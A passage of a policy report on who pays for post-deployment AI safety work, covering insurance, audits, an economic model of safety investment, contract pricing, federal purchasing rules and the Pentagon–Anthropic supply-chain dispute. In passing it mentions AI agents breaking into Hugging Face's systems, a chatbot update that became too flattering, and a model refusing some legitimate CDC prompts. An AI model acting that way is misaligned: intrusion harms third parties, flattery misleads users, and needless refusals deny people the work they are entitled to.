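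Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers could monitor developers even if the law required it, because nobody agrees on which safeguards make AI systems safe. A mandate would not settle that question, but it would bring more money and engineers to it, and the nuclear insurers' early estimates suggest that this can help before there is much accident data.

### Incident reports and audits as data for pricing

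Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to make companies report AI incidents, and they regret that regulators left the reporting of cyber incidents to insurers for two decades. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a paper from insurers and AI companies, also supports mandatory disclosure of severe incidents, along with a voluntary, anonymous database of other cases. It models the database on aviation, where pilots report near misses in return for some protection from punishment.

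A law that Illinois adopted in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2028, to have an independent audit every year. Insurers would learn from the reports how often serious failures happen, but slowly. If ten developers each had a 5% chance of a critical incident in a year, there would be an average of one report every two years. Ordinary faults, including most drift, would not be serious enough to report.

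Audits could do more, because an insurer can require a developer to hand over the result before it sets the premium. Suppose half of developers monitor their products and their insurer can't tell which. The insurer expects average claims of $0.6m and charges every developer that amount, so those that monitor get no discount. An accurate audit would restore the full $0.8m difference in premiums between developers that monitor and those that don't. But if lenient auditors pass every developer that monitors and nine out of ten that don't, the expected saving on premiums from monitoring falls to about $40,000, far below the $0.46m that monitoring and repairs cost.

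Illinois does little to prevent that leniency. According to CSIS, the state doesn't license the auditors, set rules for their independence or attach legal consequences to their findings. Connecticut plans to license up to five verification organisations in a voluntary pilot from July 2027, and their findings will count as evidence in lawsuits. CSIS recommends that model, which the non-profit Fathom developed. Fathom also sponsored the CSIS study.

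## Buying general AI systems

Unlike insurers and auditors, who judge a developer from outside, a customer already has a contract with the developer and could tie the price to safety work. Medicare can do this in medicine because it is a very large payer and the products it buys have a stated purpose. Buyers of general AI systems are smaller, and the systems have no stated purpose, although they are easier to repair than medical products.

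A developer that hosts its model can fix it without waiting for customers to install anything. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days, after users complained that the chatbot had become too flattering.

The developer also handles every request, so it could spot an error pattern that no single customer would notice, though privacy rules limit this. In August and September 2025, three bugs in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models made the models' answers worse. Anthropic later wrote that its privacy controls had limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

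Payment is harder to organise for general AI systems than in medicine. A customer that spends $1m a year with a developer earning $10bn provides a ten-thousandth of its revenue and can't dictate terms. Customers also want different things. A law firm, a school and a software company may use the same model, and no single measure, such as blood pressure, would show whether it served all three. FDA clears a device for an intended use, but a general model has none, so nobody can list in advance the tasks it should be tested on. Many of the people a general AI system can harm never bought it. Hugging Face, for example, had no contract covering the OpenAI agents that broke into its systems.

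### A model of who pays for safety

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one developer that sells access to a general AI model to several competing companies. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbot answers customers. The chatbot lowers their costs, but it sometimes gives unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, which costs the agency its reputation or a penalty. The companies act in this order:

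1. The developer decides how much safety training to give the model.
2. Each agency bargains with the developer over the access fee.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add, using its own data.
4. The agencies decide how much to sell.

The developer's profit is its access fees, minus what it spends on running the model and on safety. An agency's profit is its sales, minus production costs, accident costs, the access fee and its own spending on safety. Only the agencies pay for accidents. The developer still has a reason to invest, because a safer model is worth more to each agency and the developer gets part of that gain through bargaining.

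Suppose there are four agencies with 7m bookings each, and the developer gets half of any gain it bargains over. An agency pays $160,000 for a batch of safety data. The developer pays only $80,000, but its data fit the agencies' work less well, so *n* of the developer's batches do as much good as √*n* of an agency's own. The model's basic training counts as the developer's first batch. If an agency adds *k* batches of its own, accidents cost it $2/(*k* + √*n*) per booking.

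If the agencies' services are fairly close substitutes, Tsoy's formulas imply that cutting one agency's cost by $1 per booking raises its profit by $8m, with $7m from its existing bookings and $1m from business it takes from rivals. Each agency therefore keeps adding data until its total safety level, *k* + √*n*, reaches 10. Beyond that, another batch would bring in less than $160,000.

The developer can save the agencies some of that expense. Going from one batch to four costs it $0.24m and saves each agency one batch, or $0.64m across the four agencies. The developer collects half of that saving, $0.32m, so it goes ahead. Going on to 16 batches would cost another $0.96m and save the agencies another $1.28m, but the developer would collect only $0.64m, so it stops at four and each agency adds eight batches of its own. The agencies would gain by jointly paying the developer to do more, but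 they don't do so because each bargains separately.

Competition raises the agencies' investment above the level that would maximise the industry's profit. If the four agencies coordinated, they would stop at a safety level of about 7, because business that one agency takes from another adds nothing to their joint profit. But with eight agencies instead of four, each sells less and has less to protect, so the safety level falls from 10 to 8.2. The level that would maximise joint profit falls further, to 4.5. With 14 or more agencies, the developer takes over all the safety training, because one investment then serves so many customers.

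These levels leave out harm that the agencies don't pay for, which Tsoy adds in an extension. If every $1 that an accident costs an agency comes with $3 of uncompensated harm to customers, the best level for society in the example is about 19, nearly twice the market level.

The same formulas show what different rules would do.

| Measure | Safety level | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 10 | |
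| Agencies must reach a level of 15 | 15 | Each agency pays $0.8m more and saves about $0.47m in accident costs |
| Auditors make the developer use 16 batches | 10 | The developer does more and the agencies do less |
| Fines double the cost of accidents | 14.1 | Agencies invest more and earn less |
| A subsidy halves the agencies' data costs | 14.1 | The developer stops adding data of its own |
| A subsidy halves the developer's data costs | 10 | The developer does more and the agencies do less |

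An audit of the developer alone raises safety only if it requires more than the agencies would have made up for themselves, here more than 100 batches. Below that, it can still save money by moving the work to the firm that does it more cheaply. Rules that are too strict may drive agencies to stop using the model or the developer to leave the market. Tsoy finds no case in which a minimum standard reduces total investment. In an earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, with one developer and one customer, weak regulation could backfire. Tsoy attributes the difference partly to the lack of competition among customers in that model.

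Tsoy finds that if a regulator moves part of the existing liability from the agencies to the developer, investment stays the same, because the developer recovers the cost through its fees. But adding new liability raises investment if training can prevent most accidents. In the report's earlier worked example, however, the developer's share of the harm decided whether it monitored, because only the developer could repair the fault and the people harmed had no contract through which to pay the developer. Tsoy's result therefore applies best when the harm falls on business customers and hardly at all when it falls on outsiders.

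Tsoy assumes identical customers and perfect enforcement, and leaves out catastrophes. For post-deployment safety work, the larger gap is that all the safety spending goes on training before the product is in use. Tsoy also assumes that every company knows how the accident rate responds to data, so none has to look for faults, and that the AI model does not drift. The results describe how the parties to a contract would share a cost they can all see. The cost of monitoring is harder to share because a customer can't easily tell whether the developer has done it.

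### What current contracts pay for

Developers mostly charge businesses by the token (a fragment of a word that a model reads or writes). Customers pay for wrong answers as well as right ones, so a customer that has to repeat a task pays twice. If a fault makes an AI agent take 20% more steps to finish its work, the developer's revenue from that customer rises by roughly 20%, unless the customer notices and leaves.

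Tsoy compares usage-based prices with a flat fee on top of running costs and finds that developers invest more in safety under the flat fee. In the travel example, the developer would use about three batches of data under usage-based pricing and four under the flat fee. Charging a margin on each use makes every booking more expensive, which discourages use and leaves less gain to share. The total safety level stays at 10 because the agencies make up the difference.

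Cloud companies commonly credit customers part of the fee when a service is unavailable for longer than the contract allows. These credits don't cover wrong output from a service that is available.

Indemnities, promises to cover a customer's legal costs, are similarly narrow. In 2023 Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered to defend business customers against copyright claims over what their models produce. Microsoft's offer applies only if the customer keeps the required content filters on, so Microsoft takes on a risk in return for a safeguard it specifies. A developer could offer the same bargain for harmful errors, but the standard indemnities don't cover them. Developers' standard terms also commonly cap what they owe at about the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. A company that paid $200,000 in that period and lost $5m could recover 4% of its loss, far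 below the 57.5% at which monitoring became worthwhile in the earlier example.

Customers also need to know when the product changes. Chen, Zaharia and Zou tested OpenAI's GPT-4 in March and June 2023 and found that its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones had fallen from 84% to 51%, partly because the newer version was less likely to reason step by step when asked. To avoid such surprises, developers sell dated versions that they promise not to alter, but they also retire these versions. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model.

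A frozen model version keeps its faults as well as its strengths, and the service that runs it can still change. In 2025, bugs in how Anthropic routed and processed requests affected 16% of requests to one of its models in the worst hour, although the model itself had not changed. A customer that wants a stable product therefore has to test the service regularly, even if it has paid for a version that never changes.

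### Federal purchasing rules

The US government buys enough AI to ask for better terms. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued two memoranda to civilian agencies. One of them, M-25-21, sets rules for agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before they use it, monitor it afterwards, and stop using it if they can't meet the memorandum's minimum practices, unless a senior official grants a waiver.

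The purchasing memorandum M-25-22 tells agencies to write contracts that let them monitor a system's performance and risks throughout its use. Vendors must give notice before adding new AI features or components. The memorandum also encourages performance-based contracting, in which the agency specifies results and can attach financial incentives to them. It sets no price for monitoring, so a vendor can include the cost in its bid or do as little as the contract allows.

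A July 2025 executive order against ideological bias in AI sets principles of political neutrality and truthfulness for the language models that agencies buy. If an agency ends a contract because a model breaks these principles and the vendor fails to correct it, the vendor has to pay the cost of removing the system. An agency could use the same clause for a vendor that conceals a fault or lets a model's accuracy decline.

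The April memoranda do not cover national security systems. For those, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth instructed the Pentagon in January 2026 to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. (The Department of Defense now calls itself the Department of War.)

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon had used Claude since 2024, under a usage policy that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 it asked Anthropic to drop all restrictions. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two prohibitions, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for such uses. On 3 March 2026 Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, which barred it from Pentagon contracts and subcontracts.

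The Pentagon's case against Anthropic rested partly on the company's post-deployment work, the subject of this report. In an internal memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He also warned that the model could drift, degrading as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the Pentagon would have to run a "black box controlled by a hostile party". The appeals court in Washington noted in April that the Pentagon relied on Anthropic for regular updates to a product with built-in safeguards, according to the text of the order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). At the hearing in May, the government argued that the software might contain restrictions the government didn't know about. Anthropic's lawyer replied that the company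 could not change its tools without the military's permission, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports.

A federal judge in California, Rita Lin, found the evidence on Anthropic's side. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out how updating worked, which the government did not dispute:

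- Anthropic supplied the model and could not then see, alter or shut it down.
- A deployed model did not change by itself, and Anthropic could improve it only by training a replacement.
- Cloud companies and the Pentagon tested each replacement before approving it for use.
- A monitoring tool scored the risk of each prompt, but Anthropic could not see the scores.

By then the government had backed away from the claim about secret access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. On 27 August Lin ruled that one designation exceeded the statute and was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

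The appeals court ruled the opposite way on 25 September, by two votes to one, under the other law. That law defines a supply-chain risk with words such as "sabotage" and "manipulate", which Anthropic argued imply hostile intent. The majority disagreed, holding that a company can be a risk because of "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, found that Hegseth was responsible for weighing the risks of new technology, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic's exclusion therefore remained in force.

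Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read the law as aimed at deliberate subversion by deception. She objected that the majority would treat a contractor as a risk merely for being willing and able to enforce limits the Pentagon considered unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, shares that concern.

Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected on 20 November that the full court would take the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favored the executive. The September ruling stands until the full court agrees to rehear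 the case.

The Pentagon's worry has some basis. A buyer that receives a new model every few months has to trust that each one will do what the last one did. Built-in safeguards can also block legitimate work, as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found in 2025 when the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic and its partners were able to fix the problem because the agency reported it and the supplier could change what the agency received.

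The ruling could make that ability a liability in defence sales. A developer can reduce its exposure by handing over frozen models that it can't access, but then it can't monitor them, and problems go unfixed until the models are replaced. Yet the Pentagon wants military AI that can be modified and upgraded so that new data don't harm performance, according to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026).

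How much the ruling discourages updates depends on how later courts read it. The dispute began over usage restrictions, so a developer that accepts every lawful use may face little risk in sending updates. But it can't be sure, because the majority's test does not depend on motive, and a safeguard added to fix one fault may block a use that the Pentagon wants. The contract could reduce the conflict by letting the supplier propose changes and the buyer approve them, with a record of each change that both can inspect. The Pentagon's testing of each new Claude model came close to this arrangement.

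### Holding back part of the fee

Paying medical providers for outcomes gave them a reason to care about results, but only the results that the target measured. In an AI contract, the buyer could hold back a fifth of each quarter's fee until the system passes a test on cases that the developer has never seen. The buyer would draw these cases from its own work and replace some of them every quarter.

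Suppose the buyer checks 500 of the system's answers to customers each quarter, and the pass mark is 95%. A system that is right 96% of the time would fail about one quarter in ten by chance, and one that is right 93% of the time would pass about one quarter in twenty. Doubling the sample would make both errors less likely but double the cost of checking. If the buyer pays $2m a year, $100,000 would depend on each test, which is enough to justify checking 500 answers by hand. If it pays $20,000 a year, only $1,000 would depend on each test, and the buyer would probably not bother.

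Some sellers already go further and charge only for results. In 2023 Intercom, which makes customer-service software, introduced a price of $0.99 for each query its AI agent resolves. It counts a query as resolved if the customer says so or leaves without asking for more help. Intercom therefore also gets paid for some of the agent's worst errors, those in which a customer believes a wrong answer and leaves.

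The penalty may also fall on a firm that can't repair the model. Companies like Intercom build on other developers' models and pay them for tokens whether or not the query is resolved. They can change their instructions to the model or switch suppliers, but they can't retrain it unless the supplier lets them. Holding back fees works best for a narrow task with a checkable answer, bought from a firm that controls the whole system. The buyer and seller would struggle to agree on a test for a general assistant that staff use for everything from email to legal research.

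### Buying on condition of evidence

Medicare's coverage with evidence development produced useful registries, but some studies never started and others continued long after they had answered their question. An AI buyer could avoid both problems with a 12-month contract, renewable only after the buyer received a report on how the version in use had performed on the buyer's tasks. Each new version would need a shorter test before it replaced the old one.

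The US Office of Management and Budget's memo M-25-21 requires federal agencies to stop using high-impact AI that doesn't meet its minimum practices, and the Pentagon approved each Claude model only after testing it. Trout and colleagues recommend that governments recognise effective private safety standards in their purchasing requirements, which would spare each agency from designing its own tests. A shared standard is cheaper, but meeting it shows how a system behaves in general, not whether the system suits a particular agency's work.

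A rule that agencies must test replacement models before using them can leave too little time for the switch. If a developer gives 60 days' notice before retiring a model, an agency that takes 90 days to test the replacement has to spend a month either without the system or with an untested one. Developers could promise longer notice to customers that test, but they would then have to run old models for longer. Old versions may also lack fixes made in newer ones, so a strict testing rule can keep a known fault in use.

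The condition also depends on bargaining power. A developer that can sell to others may refuse to produce evidence for a single buyer, and a buyer that has built its work around a model will hesitate to stop using it. Medicare's threat worked because hospitals weren't paid for patients they didn't report. No AI customer can cut off a developer's income from its other customers.

### A separate fee for monitoring

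In medicine, PHTI wants insurers to pay clinicians for checking AI output. An AI contract could similarly list post-deployment safety work as a separate item with its own price and deliverables. For example, the developer could receive $200,000 a year to review a monthly sample of the buyer's cases, investigate reported faults, and tell the buyer within a day about any serious fault it finds elsewhere. The buyer could stop paying for this work if the developer stopped sending reports.

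Tsoy's closest proposal is a public subsidy for safety investment, which the government could finance partly by taxing the companies that benefit. In the travel example, a subsidy to the developer only replaced spending by the agencies. A subsidy may work better for monitoring, because individual customers can't look for fault patterns that are visible only across many customers.

As with the 100 hospitals in the earlier example, each customer of the same model has a reason to wait for another to pay. The developer could solve this by adding a monitoring charge to every contract. Spreading a $0.3m monitoring cost over $50m of sales would raise prices by 0.6%. But then no customer could withhold the money by refusing the charge, and the developer might spend it on something else.

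The buyer also has to know that the developer looked for errors. The buyer could hide known errors in the monthly sample and pay the developer according to how many it finds. If the buyer plants 20 and the developer reports 12, the monitoring probably catches around 60% of errors of that kind. This doesn't help with faults that nobody has thought of. A developer that fears lawsuits also has a reason to find the planted errors but describe the real ones vaguely, so the buyer might do better to pay an independent tester.

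Monitoring also requires access to the buyer's prompts, which some buyers will not give. Anthropic could not see any of the Pentagon's prompts. Such a buyer could pay its own staff to monitor the system and send the developer only descriptions of faults, with sensitive details removed. But the developer then could not compare faults across customers, which is the main advantage of having it do the monitoring.

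### Sharing fault records

The heart-valve registry revealed a pattern of strokes that no single hospital could have seen. A contract could require both the developer and the buyer to send fault reports to a common database, giving the model version, the type of task, the harm, and when and how the fault was repaired. Neither could then cite the contract's confidentiality clause as a reason not to report.

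Trout and colleagues propose that insurers build a shared database, modeled on CyberAcuView, a company insurers set up to share data on cyber claims. They suggest that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, run a separate system for voluntary, anonymous reports. They also want reinsurers to press insurers to adopt common categories of incident, since records that describe the same fault in different ways can't be added up.

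An AI registry could improve on the FDA's reports of device faults, which don't include how often clinicians used each product. Developers already count tokens for billing, so they could report use along with faults. If one version had 40 serious faults in 2bn requests and the next had 30 in 1bn, the newer version would have fewer faults but a higher rate, at 30 per billion requests compared with 20. Since three suppliers account for most deployments, a registry they joined would cover much of the market.

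Developers may not want to join a fault registry. Its records would help claimants and competitors, and a company that reported carefully would appear worse than one that didn't check for faults. Anonymous reports would protect developers but stop customers from comparing them, so they would do little to reward careful ones. The federal government could make reporting a condition of its purchases, as Medicare did for heart valves, and could extend the requirement to faults in the commercial product as well as the government version. A private company could ask for the same clause, but the registry would be of little use to it until many other buyers did too.

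Third parties would need their own way to report incidents to the registry. A company whose systems an AI agent has damaged may not know which model the agent used, and the developer and deployer may not know that the damage happened. A purchase contract binds only the developer and the buyer, so it can't require the damaged company to report.
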